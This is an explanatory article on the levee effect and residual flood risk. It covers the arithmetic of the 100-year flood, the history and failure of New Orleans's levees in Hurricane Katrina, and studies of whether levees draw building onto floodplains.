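# The levee effect and how to state residual risk, from flood defences to AI

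## The levee effect and residual risk defined

The levee effect is the increase in exposure, or the loss of preparedness, that results from building a flood defence. A levee (in the Netherlands, a dike) is an embankment or wall that keeps river or sea water off low land. It makes floods there rarer but not impossible. If the rarity of floods leads more people to settle and build there, or leaves existing residents less prepared, a flood that gets past the levee can do more harm than any of the floods it held back would have done.

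Residual risk is the risk that remains after accounting for the protection in place. Behind a levee, it comes from overtopping, when water flows over an intact levee, and from breach, when part of the levee collapses, sometimes at a water level it should have withstood.

This land is mostly floodplain, the flat ground beside a river. Most rivers overflow their banks once or twice a year, according to the LibreTexts chapter *Floods*. People want the land anyway because it is level, close to water and easy to build on. *Nine Fallacies of Floods* (Pielke, 1999) put the length of levees in the United States at about 25,000 miles.

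### The 100-year flood

Every levee has a design limit. In the United States the usual standard is the 100-year flood, a flood that the river has a 1% chance of reaching or exceeding in any year. The National Flood Insurance Program, the federal scheme that insures property against floods, adopted this standard in the early 1970s. The name has misled people, because a big flood one year does not lower the odds of another the next year. Pielke quotes a Midwestern mayor who thought the experts had promised, after a flood in 1965, that nothing like it would come for another century.

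The arithmetic is short. In any one year there is a 99% chance of no such flood. If the odds stay the same and each year is independent of the last, the chance of getting through N years without one is 0.99^N, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^N. For 30 years, the length of a typical American mortgage, that comes to 1 − 0.74, or 26%. Over a full century it is 63%. (Pielke's paper prints 74% for the century, which is a slip: 74% is the chance of 30 years with no such flood.)

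If a levee in front of the house holds every flood up to the 100-year level but none above it, there is still a 26% chance that at least one flood will exceed its limit before the mortgage ends. Ludy and Kondolf (2012), in *Flood risk perception in lands "protected" by 100-year levees*, compare this with the chance of a house fire over the same 30 years, which is about 4%. They also point out that levees fail for other reasons, such as earthquakes, sinking ground and human error, which the 26% does not include. Some real levees can hold larger floods than the calculation assumes, because builders add spare height above the design flood.

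The size of the 100-year flood is also uncertain, because engineers estimate it from short records of past flows. Longenecker (2019), in *Evaluating the effects of induced development on flood hazards and losses*, gives the example of Squaw Creek at Ames, Iowa, where the record began only in 1955. In 1992 the estimated 100-year flow was 10,200 cubic feet per second. After the 1993 flood, the estimate rose to 13,500. A flow of 10,000, previously considered an 80-year event, became a 42-year event. For a levee that could hold no more than that flow, the estimated chance of a larger flood within 30 years would have risen from 31% to 51%, even though the levee had not changed.

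The error can be much larger than that. At Minot, North Dakota, the levees were designed for a flow of 5,000 cubic feet per second, but in 2011 the Souris River reached nearly 29,000 there. Engineers later roughly doubled their estimate of the 100-year flow at Minot, to about 10,000.

### Risk as a product

Flood researchers usually treat risk as the probability of a flood combined with its consequences, and they split the consequences in two. Exposure is the people, property or activities that would be affected if the protection failed. Vulnerability is how much harm a given flood does to what is exposed. For property this gives a simple formula:

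expected yearly loss = yearly probability × exposure × vulnerability

"Expected" here means the average over a very long run of years. Real floods come in many sizes, and a full calculation adds up the loss at each size, but one size is enough to show the mechanism.

In a simplified example, a town has 100 million dollars of property on a floodplain that floods, on average, one year in ten, and each flood destroys everything it reaches. A levee then cuts the yearly probability of a flood to 1 in 100, and the town later grows.

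| | Before the levee | Levee, same town | Levee, exposure up tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of flooding | 1/10 | 1/100 | 1/100 |
| Property exposed | $100 million | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Expected yearly loss | $10 million | $1 million | $10 million |
| Cost of one flood | $100 million | $100 million | $1 billion |

Tenfold growth in exposure is the break-even point, because the levee cut the probability of a flood tenfold. If exposure triples, the expected yearly loss is 3 million dollars, still well below what it was before the levee. If exposure grows more than tenfold, the town loses more in an average year than it did with no levee.

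As people become less prepared for floods, it takes less growth in exposure to cancel the levee's benefit. Suppose households accustomed to floods lose half the value of what the water reaches, because they move the car and carry things upstairs, while unprepared households lose three quarters. Less than a sevenfold increase in exposure would then be enough.

The first and last columns of the table have the same expected loss, but the floods differ in size and frequency. Over a century, the unprotected town would average about ten floods at 100 million dollars each, and the grown town would average one at a billion. A town may well be able to rebuild after the smaller flood but not after the larger. The levee also raises the chance of passing 30 years with no flood from about 4% to 74%, so most people who spend a working life behind it will never see it fail.

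The table compares the town before and after the levee, but the proper comparison is with what would have happened without the levee. This caution matters for all the evidence on levees, because towns grow for many reasons. If this town would have doubled in size anyway, its expected yearly loss without the levee would have reached 20 million dollars. In that case, the levee has halved the expected loss, even with tenfold growth.

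### White, Tobin and Burby

In 1891, before the levee effect had a name, the American scientist WJ McGee complained that as the population grew, people had "rushed into" the flood's "chosen path". The modern argument starts with the geographer Gilbert White, whose University of Chicago dissertation appeared as *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945). "Floods are 'acts of God,' but flood losses are largely acts of man," White wrote. He argued that by stopping small floods, levees and dams encouraged building that a larger flood would wreck, while the quiet years in between lulled residents into feeling safe. He wanted planners to consider other measures too, such as zoning and flood-resistant buildings. His aim was to make the best use of floodplains while limiting the damage, not to empty them. Macdonald, Chester and colleagues, in *The significance of Gilbert F. White's 1945 paper 'Human adjustments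 to floods'*, credit the work with changing how researchers think about hazard and risk well beyond flooding.

In the 1950s White led a follow-up study of American cities. A contemporary account, Resources' *The Rush to Build Below the Flood Marks*, reports that the country had spent 4 billion dollars on flood protection since 1936, yet average yearly flood losses had kept rising. This was the study's main finding, but it doesn't by itself show that levees were to blame, since the country also grew richer and more populous over those two decades. The timing of development is more direct evidence of cause, because developers were moving onto floodplains as soon as the government announced new works, before construction had begun. White's group called the Army Corps of Engineers, the federal agency that builds many of the levees, "one of the major real estate developers in the country", though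 an unwitting one.

The phrase "levee effect" came later and originally meant something different. Longenecker traces it to a 1962 dissertation by the geographer Ian Burton, who used it for farmers who had filled the protected land and began planting on the unprotected river side of the levee. The present meaning comes mostly from Tobin (1995), in *The Levee Love Affair*, written after the great Midwestern flood of 1993, when about 70% of the levees in the upper Midwest failed. Tobin granted that levees are cheap, easy to build and in many respects effective, but argued that residents come to think the levee has ended flooding. They then stop taking precautions, and more building follows on land that now seems safe. When a flood exceeds the design, losses can be higher than they would have been without the levee. Tobin was more cautious about this than later writers have tended to be, limiting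 the claim to "certain circumstances" and noting that nobody had yet studied the effect comprehensively.

Burby (2006) widened the idea after the flooding of New Orleans in *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy*. Burby's safe development paradox is that the federal government, in trying to make hazardous areas safer, substantially increased the potential for catastrophic loss. The policies responsible include insurance and building rules as well as levees, so the paradox can appear where there is no levee. The Association of State Floodplain Managers' *How the 'Safe Development Paradox' Shapes Risky Floodplain Growth* describes one such case, in which new building clusters just outside the line that marks the 100-year floodplain on official maps. Flood insurance is not required beyond that line, but flooding is still possible there.

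In *The Safe Development Paradox in Flood Risk Management*, Breen, Kebede and König (2022) reviewed 42 articles and found "levee effect", "safe development paradox" and "safety dilemma" all in use for the same process. It is more useful to keep "levee effect" for flood defences and "safe development paradox" for the wider range of safety policies.

### More building, less preparedness, larger losses

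Tobin's account runs together three claims that can be true or false separately.

One claim, about exposure, is that levees lead to more building. Testing it requires counting houses behind levees and on comparable land without them. For example, Georgic and Klaiber (2022) found in *A Flood of Construction* that new levees raised the rate of house building by more than half. Such counts don't measure what residents believe or how prepared they are.

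Another claim is that levees make people less prepared. This concerns vulnerability, and it could be true even in a town where nobody has built a house in fifty years. The evidence comes from asking people what they expect and checking what they have done to prepare. *An interdisciplinary research agenda to explore the unintended consequences*, a 2018 opinion article by flood researchers, treats settlement and complacency as the subjects of different studies.

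The most publicized claim about levees is that they lead to larger losses in rare floods. Extra building does not automatically have this effect, because new houses may stand on raised ground and a richer town may have better warnings and roads out. The claim that levees "increase flood losses" is also ambiguous, because it may refer to the cost of one bad flood or to the yearly average, and a levee can easily raise the first while lowering the second. In the worked example, any growth in exposure makes the rare flood more expensive, but the expected yearly loss stays below its old level until exposure has grown tenfold.

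A case from Bangladesh shows how hard it is to establish that a levee increased deaths. In 1964 new levees went up around the village of Char Jabbar, and many people moved in behind them. In November 1970 a cyclone drove water over the levees and about 6,000 people died. *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality*, a 2020 paper on flooding along the country's Jamuna River, opens with this history as an example of a levee that increased deaths overall. That may well be right, but confirming it would require knowing how many of the dead had come because of the levees, where they would otherwise have been living, and how unprotected villages nearby fared in the same storm.

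### Moral hazard, and building that makes sense

Economists use "moral hazard" for a different problem, in which people take more risk because someone else will bear the cost. The two problems often occur together. A policy paper from the Mercatus Center, an American research centre, written after Hurricane Katrina, describes a cycle in which public flood protection gives a false impression of safety and federal money then pays for the losses. But either problem can occur alone. A homeowner who has no insurance or hope of aid, and believes the levee cannot fail, shows the levee effect without moral hazard. If a developer knows the exact odds of a flood and sells the houses before one comes, that is moral hazard without a mistaken belief. Better information might help the homeowner, but it would not change the behaviour of the developer, who needs to bear the cost of the risk.

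Burby's second paradox, about local government, does not fit either pattern neatly. Residents suffer the most in a disaster, yet their local officials pay too little attention to limiting the danger. Federal aid cannot fully explain this, since residents still bear so much of the loss.

A third possibility, which writing on the levee effect tends to pass over, is that people build behind the levee because the land really is safer, and that they are right to. In the town that grew tenfold, the original owners used to lose 10 million dollars in an average year and now lose 1 million. The newcomers, with 900 million dollars of property, lose 9 million a year, or one cent for each dollar of property. If living there rather than at the next-best site is worth more than that to them, and they know the odds and pay for their own losses, then everyone may be better off even though the town's expected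 loss is the same as before the levee. Growth behind a levee is therefore not by itself evidence of error. White's group accepted in the 1950s that floodplain building could be warranted where the occupants understood the risk and did not increase the danger to others. The second condition matters because levees can worsen flooding upstream and downstream.

Levees are sometimes justified mainly by the growth they would bring. Longenecker describes a 2004 study by the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal development agency, of higher levees along the Mississippi and Illinois rivers. About 95% of the benefits it counted came from economic development and construction, and only a small share came from avoided flood damage. Growth is a coherent reason to build a levee, but Longenecker objects that the study did not subtract the losses the new development might later suffer, or examine whether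 the same houses and factories could have been built on safer land that was already available.

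## New Orleans before and after Hurricane Katrina

Burby's safe development paradox rests largely on the case of New Orleans. On August 29, 2005, Hurricane Katrina flooded about 80% of the city, mostly through or over the levees and floodwalls of a federal protection project. Burby argued that the project had drawn people onto the land that flooded. The best-known evidence is that 79% of the benefits used to justify the project were to come from future development. The figure is genuine, but the engineers who produced it did not mean that the levees would cause the development.

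### The 1965 project

New Orleans lies between the Mississippi River and Lake Pontchartrain, a shallow lake connected to the Gulf of Mexico. A hurricane can drive Gulf water into the lake and from there into the city. The Army Corps of Engineers' *Interim Survey Report* (1962) proposed a barrier across the lake's eastern inlets, with gates to close before a storm, and higher levees along the shore and around the eastern suburbs. The Corps designed the project for a storm it expected about once in 200 years. Hurricane Betsy flooded much of eastern New Orleans in September 1965, and Congress authorised the project the next month.

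The Corps valued the benefits at 53.2 million dollars a year, nearly all from preventing flood damage. Its estimates for each area show where it expected those benefits.

| Area | Yearly damage prevented, 1962 buildings | Yearly damage prevented, with expected growth |
|---|---|---|
| Older New Orleans | $2.7 million | $3.0 million |
| Jefferson Parish | $2.2 million | $10.2 million |
| Citrus (eastern New Orleans) | $4.5 million | $22.1 million |
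| New Orleans East | 0 | $11.5 million |
| Chalmette | $1.2 million | $4.8 million |
| Elsewhere | $0.2 million | $0.8 million |
| Total | $10.8 million | $52.4 million |

Existing buildings account for 21% of the total. Burby took the 21% and 79% split from *Cost, Schedule, And Performance Problems Of The Lake Pontchartrain And Vicinity, Louisiana* (1976), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors. Burby's 2006 paper, as quoted in Beatley's *Planning for Coastal Resilience* (2009), calls the 79% "extraordinary" and attributes it to development that the levees would make feasible. *The Problems of Containment and the Promise of Planning*, by Burby, Nelson and Sanchez, likewise describes it as development "made possible by the project".

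But according to the next sentence of the GAO report, the Corps considered future development outside St. Charles Parish, which lies to the west, inevitable with or without the project. The 1962 survey supports this. The Corps estimated the growth it expected without new levees, then counted the damage the levees would prevent to those future buildings. It separately listed the increase in land values that the project itself would cause, $0.7 million a year, or just over 1% of the benefits. The 79% therefore measures how much growth the Corps expected, not how much of that growth the levees would cause.

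The Corps may have been wrong to assume that the marsh would be built on even without the levee, and the assumption helped its case. It allowed the Corps to count the protection of future houses as a benefit. If nobody would have built there without the levee, there would have been no damage to prevent. So if Burby is right about the cause of the growth, the Corps overstated the project's benefits several times over. Even so, the project as a whole would have passed its economic test without the growth. It cost about 3.1 million dollars a year, and the benefits from existing buildings alone were about 3.5 times that.

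The survey also contains an early estimate of residual risk. The Corps put the remaining damage with the project in place at $46,000 a year, counting only storms larger than the design storm and making no allowance for a new wall failing early. It did expect residual risk to rise with exposure. In Citrus, it estimated the remaining yearly damage at $24,100 with the buildings of 1962 and $176,000 once the area had filled up.

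### Building in the east

Citrus and New Orleans East were mostly low, wet land. Burby and colleagues name three federal policies that made it profitable to build there: the new Interstate 10, the levees, and the flood insurance programme that Congress created in 1968. One corporation owned 32,000 acres and advertised a planned community for 250,000 people. The oil bust of the 1980s ended that plan, but by 2000 about 22,000 new homes stood on the former swamps of the east.

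Building rules did little to limit the exposure. In 1962 the Corps had recommended that local governments consider zoning and building codes, at their own expense. The city's planning commission instead endorsed expansion into the east in 1966 and 1970. Its 1999 land-use plan advertised vacant tracts of several thousand acres there and did not mention the flood hazard. Flood insurance was available, but many owners did not have to buy it, partly because FEMA's recognition of a levee changes the flood map for the land behind it. Coastal Heritage (2006) describes a homeowner in the Lower Ninth Ward whose mortgage lender had said that flood insurance was unnecessary.

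It is unclear how much of this development would have happened without the project. Jefferson Parish, the suburb to the west, grew from 13,400 people in 1930 to 133,000 in 1960, before the project existed, although an older federal levee already ran along its lakefront. In New Orleans East, plans for a drainage system were well advanced by 1962. Both cases suggest that development would have come anyway, but developers may already have expected federal protection. The Corps had held public hearings on hurricane protection in 1956, and White's group had found developers elsewhere moving in ahead of federal works.

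The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers later became more doubtful that its levees attracted development at all. Its *Data for Testifying Officers on FY 1985 Civil Works Budget* (1983) no longer counted a benefit of about $15 million a year from more intensive use of protected land, on the grounds that little nearby land had a much lower hurricane flood risk. On this view, people who did not build in the eastern swamps would have built somewhere else that could flood.

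The population of New Orleans, however, fell from at least 593,000 in 1960 to about 437,000 just before Katrina. In 1962 the Corps had expected the metropolitan area to pass 2 million people within fifty years, and it used such projections to argue that nearly all the available land would fill up. According to The Data Center's *Housing Development and Abandonment in New Orleans*, older neighbourhoods lost thousands of households between 1960 and 1980 as people moved to newer ones near the lake and, above all, to New Orleans East. With its population falling, the city had no obvious need to build on the swamp. Within New Orleans, then, the levees' most likely contribution was to help people move onto more dangerous ground, which a count of residents would not show.

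### What failed in August 2005

The system was still incomplete when Katrina hit. By 1976 the GAO was reporting that the completion date had slipped from 1978 to 1991 and the estimated cost had quadrupled. The Corps never built the barrier across the inlets. It switched to higher levees in the mid-1980s because of environmental litigation, cost and local preferences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protecting New Orleans*.

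The change left the city's drainage canals exposed. These canals run from deep inside New Orleans to the lake and carry rainwater pumped from the low streets. The Corps had expected the design storm to raise the lake to no more than about 6.5 feet along the city's shore if the barrier was closed. Without the barrier, a much higher surge could travel up the canals. The Corps preferred gates at the mouths of two of them, but the Congressional Research Service found that local sponsors chose to build floodwalls along the banks instead. *Study Corps decisions not Orleans Levee Board doomed canal walls in Katrina* (Schleifstein, 2018) reports a peer-reviewed study that blames the Corps' design decisions for the floodwalls' failure. Both findings can be true, because choosing walls over gates did not mean the walls had to be poorly designed.

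The Corps set up a task force, known as IPET, to carry out the official investigation. As quoted by the National Academies, IPET concluded that overtopping and the erosion that followed caused all the major breaches except four, which were failures of foundation design. One of these was on the 17th Street Canal, two on the London Avenue Canal and one on the Inner Harbor Navigation Canal. In each case the foundation gave way before the water reached the design level. *Levee Failture Clarification*, a letter to the engineering magazine ENR, cites IPET's figures for the drainage canals, where the surge was about 11 feet and the design surge was about 12.

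Elsewhere, the surge and waves exceeded what the levees were designed for. Water ran over the top and washed many of them away. According to the IPET summary in PI Process Instrumentation's *IPET Report on Flood Control During Katrina*, some sections were also unfinished, some were lower than Congress had authorised, and some were made of soil that eroded easily. A complete system at full height would have reduced the losses, though IPET thought extensive flooding was inevitable in such a storm. It also found that the designers had given little thought to how the system would behave once a storm exceeded its limits.

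IPET had suggested that the way the canal walls failed was new to engineers. But an independent team funded by the National Science Foundation saw little justification for saying that nobody could have anticipated this type of failure, according to the Senate inquiry's chapter *Why the New Orleans Levees Failed*.

Water flooded more than 100,000 residential buildings and stood in many areas for up to six weeks, in places 10 to 15 feet deep, as Nelson, Ehrenfeucht and Laska report. *Reconstruction of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina* (Kates, Colten and colleagues, 2007) estimates that 1,570 Louisiana residents died, most of them from New Orleans. That was an early count, and officials were still reviewing deaths in other states. The paper puts the monetary loss in the city at 40 to 50 billion dollars, of which 20 to 22 billion was direct property damage and most of the rest was emergency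 assistance.

### Growth, bad walls and false security

The Senate inquiry found that the heart of the city flooded through breaches on the 17th Street and London Avenue canals. Much of the older city therefore flooded because walls failed in water they should have held. Most of the overtopped levees were farther east, around New Orleans East, the Lower Ninth Ward and St. Bernard Parish, so the newest development flooded mainly because the storm was too big for its levees.

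Homes built because of the 1965 project made up, at most, roughly a fifth of the flooded homes in the city. This upper limit assumes that none of the 22,000 newer homes in the east would have existed without the project, and that all of them flooded. The true share is probably lower, because some of those homes would have been built anyway. The estimate leaves out Jefferson and St. Bernard parishes and the effect of earlier defences. Kates and colleagues trace the levee effect back to the pumps, levees and lakefront seawall that opened the land north of the old city to housing in the first half of the twentieth century. Counting that growth would make the levee effect much larger, but the federal project did not cause it.

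The loss can't be divided into one percentage for bad engineering and another for growth, because risk is the probability of a flood multiplied by the damage it would do. In a neighbourhood that exists because of a levee and floods because its wall was badly designed, either a sound wall or leaving the land undeveloped would have prevented most of the loss, so both causes can be responsible for the same ruined house.

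The evidence that people felt falsely secure is stronger for officials than for residents. In its 1983 budget papers, the Corps promised "essentially complete protection" to 151,580 acres, nearly half of them woodland, swamp or marsh. The city's 1999 plan left out the flood hazard. Yet Kates and colleagues describe repeated warnings from scientists and journalists in the four years before Katrina, including some about 130,000 residents who would have trouble leaving.

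Staying behind also does not show that residents trusted the levees. Campanella (2020) estimates in *Geographies of New Orleans* that about 100,000 people, one in every four or five, remained in the city, and notes that many could not have left even if they had wanted to. Most residents did leave, but they may still have believed that their houses would be dry when they returned. Evacuation figures cannot show whether they believed this.

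Katrina showed that a federal floodwall can collapse below its design load, and that a city can fill protected land with houses and lose them in a day. A single disaster can't show how often levees attract development, and New Orleans is a poor sample for that question, since researchers study it because it flooded. Katrina also doesn't show that the city would have been better off without the project. The Corps estimated that the partly built works prevented $91 million of damage in Hurricane Camille in 1969, and any fair assessment of the project has to include storms like that one.

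### The rebuilt system

After the storm, some planners wanted a smaller city. Horne (2025), in *No & yes, post-Katrina*, recalls the "Green Dot Plan", which failed to stop people rebuilding their homes on former marshland. The city would again depend on its levees, and Congress told the Corps to quickly restore protection to the 100-year level. According to Brookings' *Twenty Years after Hurricane Katrina and the failures of the federal levees*, Congress chose that level because the area needed it to become insurable and financeable again, not because Congress thought it was enough.

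The new 100-year standard was nominally lower than that of the old project, which was meant to withstand a storm expected once in 200 years or more. The chance of a larger storm within a 30-year mortgage is about 26% at the 100-year standard, compared with 14% at 1 in 200. However, the old system never delivered its promised standard, so in that respect the comparison is unfair to the new one.

The Corps also changed the name from "Hurricane Protection Project", used for the 1965 works, to "Hurricane and Storm Damage Risk Reduction System". "Risk reduction" is more accurate than "protection" because it implies that some risk remains. But a homeowner can't tell from the name how much remains, or what would happen to the house if a wall broke.

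In 2019 the Corps warned that the ground was sinking and the sea rising, and that without further work the levees would no longer meet the 100-year standard. Brookings says the city, rather than the federal government, is responsible for keeping up with such changes, even where the federal government built the levees.

In August 2025, Louisiana's Coastal Protection and Restoration Authority (2025) published a study that found the investment economically justified. It simulated a storm like Hurricane Isaac, which the rebuilt system had withstood in 2012. The study allowed for levee breaches in the scenario without the investment, but included only rain and overtopping in the scenario with the rebuilt system, because the levees had not breached in Isaac. Assuming no breaches is reasonable for a storm the levees have already survived, but the study does not show what would happen in a larger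 one. The Corps' 1962 estimate of $46,000 a year also left out breaches of the new works.

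## Whether levees increase building in floodplains: land and housing data

To measure how often levees increase building on low land, and by how much, researchers need data on many levees, including those that have never failed. They also need a suitable comparison, which is hard to find because governments do not place levees at random.

### Why a plain comparison misleads

CapRadio's *Scientists say levees can increase flood risk and long term damage* (2016) quotes Pinter, a researcher at the University of California, Davis, as saying that the levees around Sacramento's Natomas district were built "for the purpose of encouraging construction". Growth in Natomas may well have depended on the levees, but this is little evidence of what a levee would do in a town that nobody was planning to expand.

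The Army Corps of Engineers' approval process probably favours growing towns. *Private Benefits from Public Investment in Climate Adaptation and Resilience* (Bradt and Aldy, 2023) describes that process: Congress authorises each levee separately, the benefits are supposed to exceed the costs, and a local sponsor pays up to 45% of the design and construction. In New Orleans, the Corps counted damage prevented to houses that did not yet exist. A town that expects to grow can pass the cost-benefit test more easily and can better afford its share. If so, growth behind levees would outpace growth elsewhere even if levees did nothing to encourage it.

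The bias can also be in the opposite direction. Ouazad and Kahn (2025), in *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments*, found that city neighbourhoods that later got levees had lower house values and fewer people per acre in 1940 than other neighbourhoods. If these neighbourhoods would have stagnated without levees, simply comparing them with the others could miss a real effect.

A before-and-after comparison can also count some of the building that a levee causes as part of the baseline, because people may build in anticipation of the levee. Ouazad and Kahn begin with a 1977 argument by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott that people will build in a floodplain before any levee exists if they know the government will protect it once it has enough houses. White's group had seen developers do much the same in the 1950s.

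The usual remedy is a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change behind levees with the change over the same years on land without them. For building rates it comes down to a ratio of ratios:

effect = (rate after ÷ rate before, behind levees) ÷ (rate after ÷ rate before, on comparison land)

This comparison removes the effect of any permanent difference between the two kinds of land, and of anything that affects both equally, such as a national housing boom. It does not remove the effect of a local boom that would have reached the protected land anyway. The result depends on the assumption that, without the levee, both kinds of land would have changed in the same proportion.

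### Building rates before and after a levee

The broadest American evidence comes from Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*. They used thousands of levee systems from the National Levee Database and about 70 years of yearly land-cover maps. They aligned the levees by year of construction, added together the urban area behind them, and compared how fast it grew before and after. Urban expansion sped up by 62% in the protected floodplains and by 29% in the surrounding counties. If the counties are a fair guide to what would have happened without the levees, the levees raised the pace of expansion by about a quarter (1.62/1.29 ≈ 1.26).

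County figures may not be a fair guide to growth in the protected floodplain. A county may include hills, farms and distant suburbs, while that floodplain often lies near the old centre of a river town. The results also varied a lot around the average. In some counties urban growth slowed after the levee was built, and in others it was too irregular for a straight line to describe well. The effect was stronger in the central and western United States.

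Ding and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that people saw floodplains as more habitable once a levee was there. Land-cover maps can't show this, because they record only where land became urban. The maps also miss growth that takes up no new land, such as a block of flats replacing a row of houses.

Georgic and Klaiber counted housing development instead. They estimated that levees increased the building rate by more than 50%, after allowing for the change on land without levees. Their estimate is therefore comparable with the 26% from Ding's figures, and about twice as large. The two need not conflict, because one measures houses and the other urban area, and the number of houses on protected land could grow faster than the urban area does. Georgic and Klaiber used a Poisson regression, a standard method for counts, with a separate baseline for each place so that growth in naturally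 fast-growing places would not be mistaken for a levee effect. In a second analysis, of how long development took to arrive, they found that levees were still inducing building decades later, though in declining amounts.

Longenecker made a similar comparison with tax records from eight American cities and found that levees were associated with a larger total value of housing at risk. This is weaker evidence of building because the total can also rise when each house is worth more. Longenecker's comparison land was also outside the floodplain, where riverside attractions and old industrial sites would matter less.

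### House prices

If a levee makes land more valuable, it gives developers a reason to build there. In the 2025 version of their paper, Bradt and Aldy estimate that Army Corps levees raise the value of homes behind them by 3 to 4%. They compared repeat sales of the same homes and included only levees built since 1990, because good sales records don't go back further. Nearby homes outside the protected area lost 1 to 5% of their value, since a levee can push water onto neighbouring land.

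If a levee harms the land beside it, comparing that land with the protected land exaggerates the gain, because the unprotected land no longer shows what would have happened without the levee. This matters for every study in this section. In their 2023 draft, Bradt and Aldy estimated that the levees raised the value of protected homes by $862 million and lowered the value of nearby homes by $631 million. About 30% of the projects they examined harmed homes in a different county from the one protected, and officials in the protected county would have had little reason to consider that harm.

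A 3 to 4% price rise is a modest incentive, and it doesn't suggest that buyers think the levee has eliminated floods. It may even be about right, given a real fall in risk and the cheaper insurance that often comes with a levee. The price rise also doesn't show whether more houses were built. A levee raises prices without adding houses where there is no room to build, but where building is easy, the number of houses may rise a good deal while prices barely move.

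Ouazad and Kahn tracked prices and numbers over a much longer period, using census tracts (roughly neighbourhoods) in 59 metropolitan areas from 1940 to 2010. This period includes the many federal levees built after the Flood Control Act of 1936. In their simplest comparison, average house values behind levees had risen by about 15% by 1960, relative to other tracts in the same county, and the gain later shrank to about 9%. Much of the gain was catching up, since houses in these tracts had been worth 15 to 21% less in 1940 than those in tracts just outside the leveed areas.

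Ouazad and Kahn's findings on the number of people and houses depend on the method. In the simple comparison, the protected tracts gained people and houses for about four decades and then fell behind, so the estimates for 2000 and 2010 were negative. In the method they prefer, which compares tracts within a mile or less of the edge of the protected area, the protected side became denser throughout.

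The second method relies on the fact that flood risk changes gradually with height above the river, whereas the official boundary of the protected area is a sharp line. A jump in prices or population at the line should therefore come from the line itself. The appeal of living near the river also changes gradually, so it should not produce a jump. But the method mostly measures the effect of being officially "protected" on ground near the edge, where the levee makes the least physical difference. It is less informative about the low ground in the middle, where a breach would do the most harm. Ouazad and Kahn did not date each levee separately in either method, so their figures for 1950 probably include some land that did not yet have a levee.

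The wish to live near cities is a rival explanation for growth on risky land, and it doesn't depend on levees. Lin, McDermott and Michaels examined housing along the Atlantic and Gulf coasts of the United States. In 1990 the housing stock still reflected a long habit of avoiding low ground. Over the next twenty years, net new building was about as common on land prone to flooding and rising seas as on safer land, and within densely built areas it was more common on the risky land. Lin and colleagues doubt that ignorance or the expectation of a bailout can explain this pattern. They think people accept the risk to live near a city, and that by 1990 the safer land close to cities had largely filled up. The claim that safer land had filled up is an inference from the pattern they report, not a measurement. Since many levees stand beside cities, some of the building behind them would have happened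 for the same reason.

### Evidence from other countries

The Jamuna River in Bangladesh is close to a natural experiment because it has had a levee on only its right bank since the 1960s, and the authorities have reliably maintained that levee only in certain places. *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality* (Ferdous et al.) compares two urban and two rural areas with different levels of protection. Population density had grown faster in the better protected areas, and more property was exposed there. Death rates in the 2017 floods were lower in the less protected areas.

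The pattern is striking, but it rests on four places. Two are towns, and towns tend to grow faster than villages and to have better-maintained levees, whether or not the levees attract anyone. The death rates come from a single flood season, and the flooding may not have been equally severe in all four areas.

In Italy's Po valley, Domeneghetti and colleagues (2015) also found that towns had spread across the protected floodplain, leaving more property exposed. They could not establish that the levees were the cause, partly because they lacked detailed records of what kind of buildings had gone up. Their study is a useful check on the others, many of which treat the same finding, more buildings behind the levees than before, as confirmation of the levee effect.

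Some economists count the same growth as a success. After a flood in 1997 covered about a third of Wroclaw, in Poland, the authorities spent two decades rebuilding its defences. In *Assessing Secondary Benefits of Urban Flood Protection Projects*, a World Bank paper, Yu, Goldblatt and colleagues (2025) found that land and house values, built-up area and night-time brightness all grew faster in the newly protected districts than in the rest of the city. They list this growth as a "secondary benefit" of the investment. It can be both a benefit and a risk, because new buildings have value and are also exposed to the next flood that gets through. Yu and colleagues say that their property sales data did not establish that the defences caused the growth.

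In Niigata, Japan, a diversion channel completed in 1924 made the city safer, and in the 1930s and 1940s developers reclaimed parts of the riverbed that no longer seemed necessary. This narrowed the river so much that the government had to dig a second channel, completed in 1972. *Short-term optimization, long-term vulnerability* (Ishiwatari, Fukuwatari and Kawasaki, 2026) puts the cost of that work at 365 billion yen, about $2.4 billion. The reclamation raised the probability of a flood as well as the exposure, while simple accounts of the levee effect include only the added exposure of houses behind the levee. Niigata is a single case with no comparison city, but the causal link is easier to trace than in most cases because reclaiming the riverbed would have been plainly dangerous without the first channel.

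Zhao, Yamazaki and colleagues (2026), in *New Insights Into Global Flood Hazard and Risk Considering Levees*, report that urbanisation worldwide over the past four decades has been substantially faster in levee-protected areas than in unprotected ones. They attribute this to the protection. However, their conference abstract describes no correction for where governments chose to put levees, and their model uses estimated levees for many rivers. They also report that floods affect about as many people today, with levees, as they did in earlier decades without them, because population growth has offset most of the benefit. With the same growth but no levees, floods would affect far more people.

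### What the reviews count

A systematic review of case studies published in English up to the end of 2023 seems to settle the question. Of 32 studies of the levee effect, 24 supported it, two were inconclusive (one of them the Po study) and one refuted it. The other five seem to have mentioned the effect without testing it. If so, 24 of the 27 studies that tested it supported it.

But only 14 of those 24 studies found more development in protected areas. Others found less preparedness or larger losses, and some found more than one of these effects. The single refutation, from Brisbane, Australia, was mainly about whether people living below a dam felt safe. So the review contains no study that looked for extra building and reported none, though the Po study comes closest.

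The standard for "support" was also low. About 40% of the studies looked only at exposure or the flood hazard, so a town that had grown behind its levee could count as a confirmation even if every other town in the region had grown as fast. The reviewers warn that growth alone can't establish the effect. They also counted a case as a confirmation if officials were already working to reduce the problem, on the grounds that the problem must still be there.

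The reviews may also have missed studies that found no effect. The reviewers searched for terms such as "levee effect", which appear mostly in papers by people looking for one. An economist who studied land use near levees and found nothing might never use the phrase, and might have trouble publishing the result. The earlier review, by Breen and colleagues, excluded work that had not been peer reviewed, which might include some of the missing null results. Of its 42 articles, 25 dealt with the United States and 69% concerned river floods alone. The two reviews draw on much the same pool of studies, so their agreement adds little evidence. Because the studies measure such different things, nobody has been able to combine them into a single estimate or run the usual statistical checks for missing results.

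The count of 24 is therefore weak evidence of how large the effect is, or even how common it is. The few studies with a proper comparison group deserve far more weight, and almost all of them are American.

### How large, and for how long

Suppose Georgic and Klaiber's figure holds indefinitely, so that a levee raises the number of houses built each year by half. The total number of houses would still never be more than 50% higher than without the levee, because only new construction rises by half, and the houses that were already there are in both totals.

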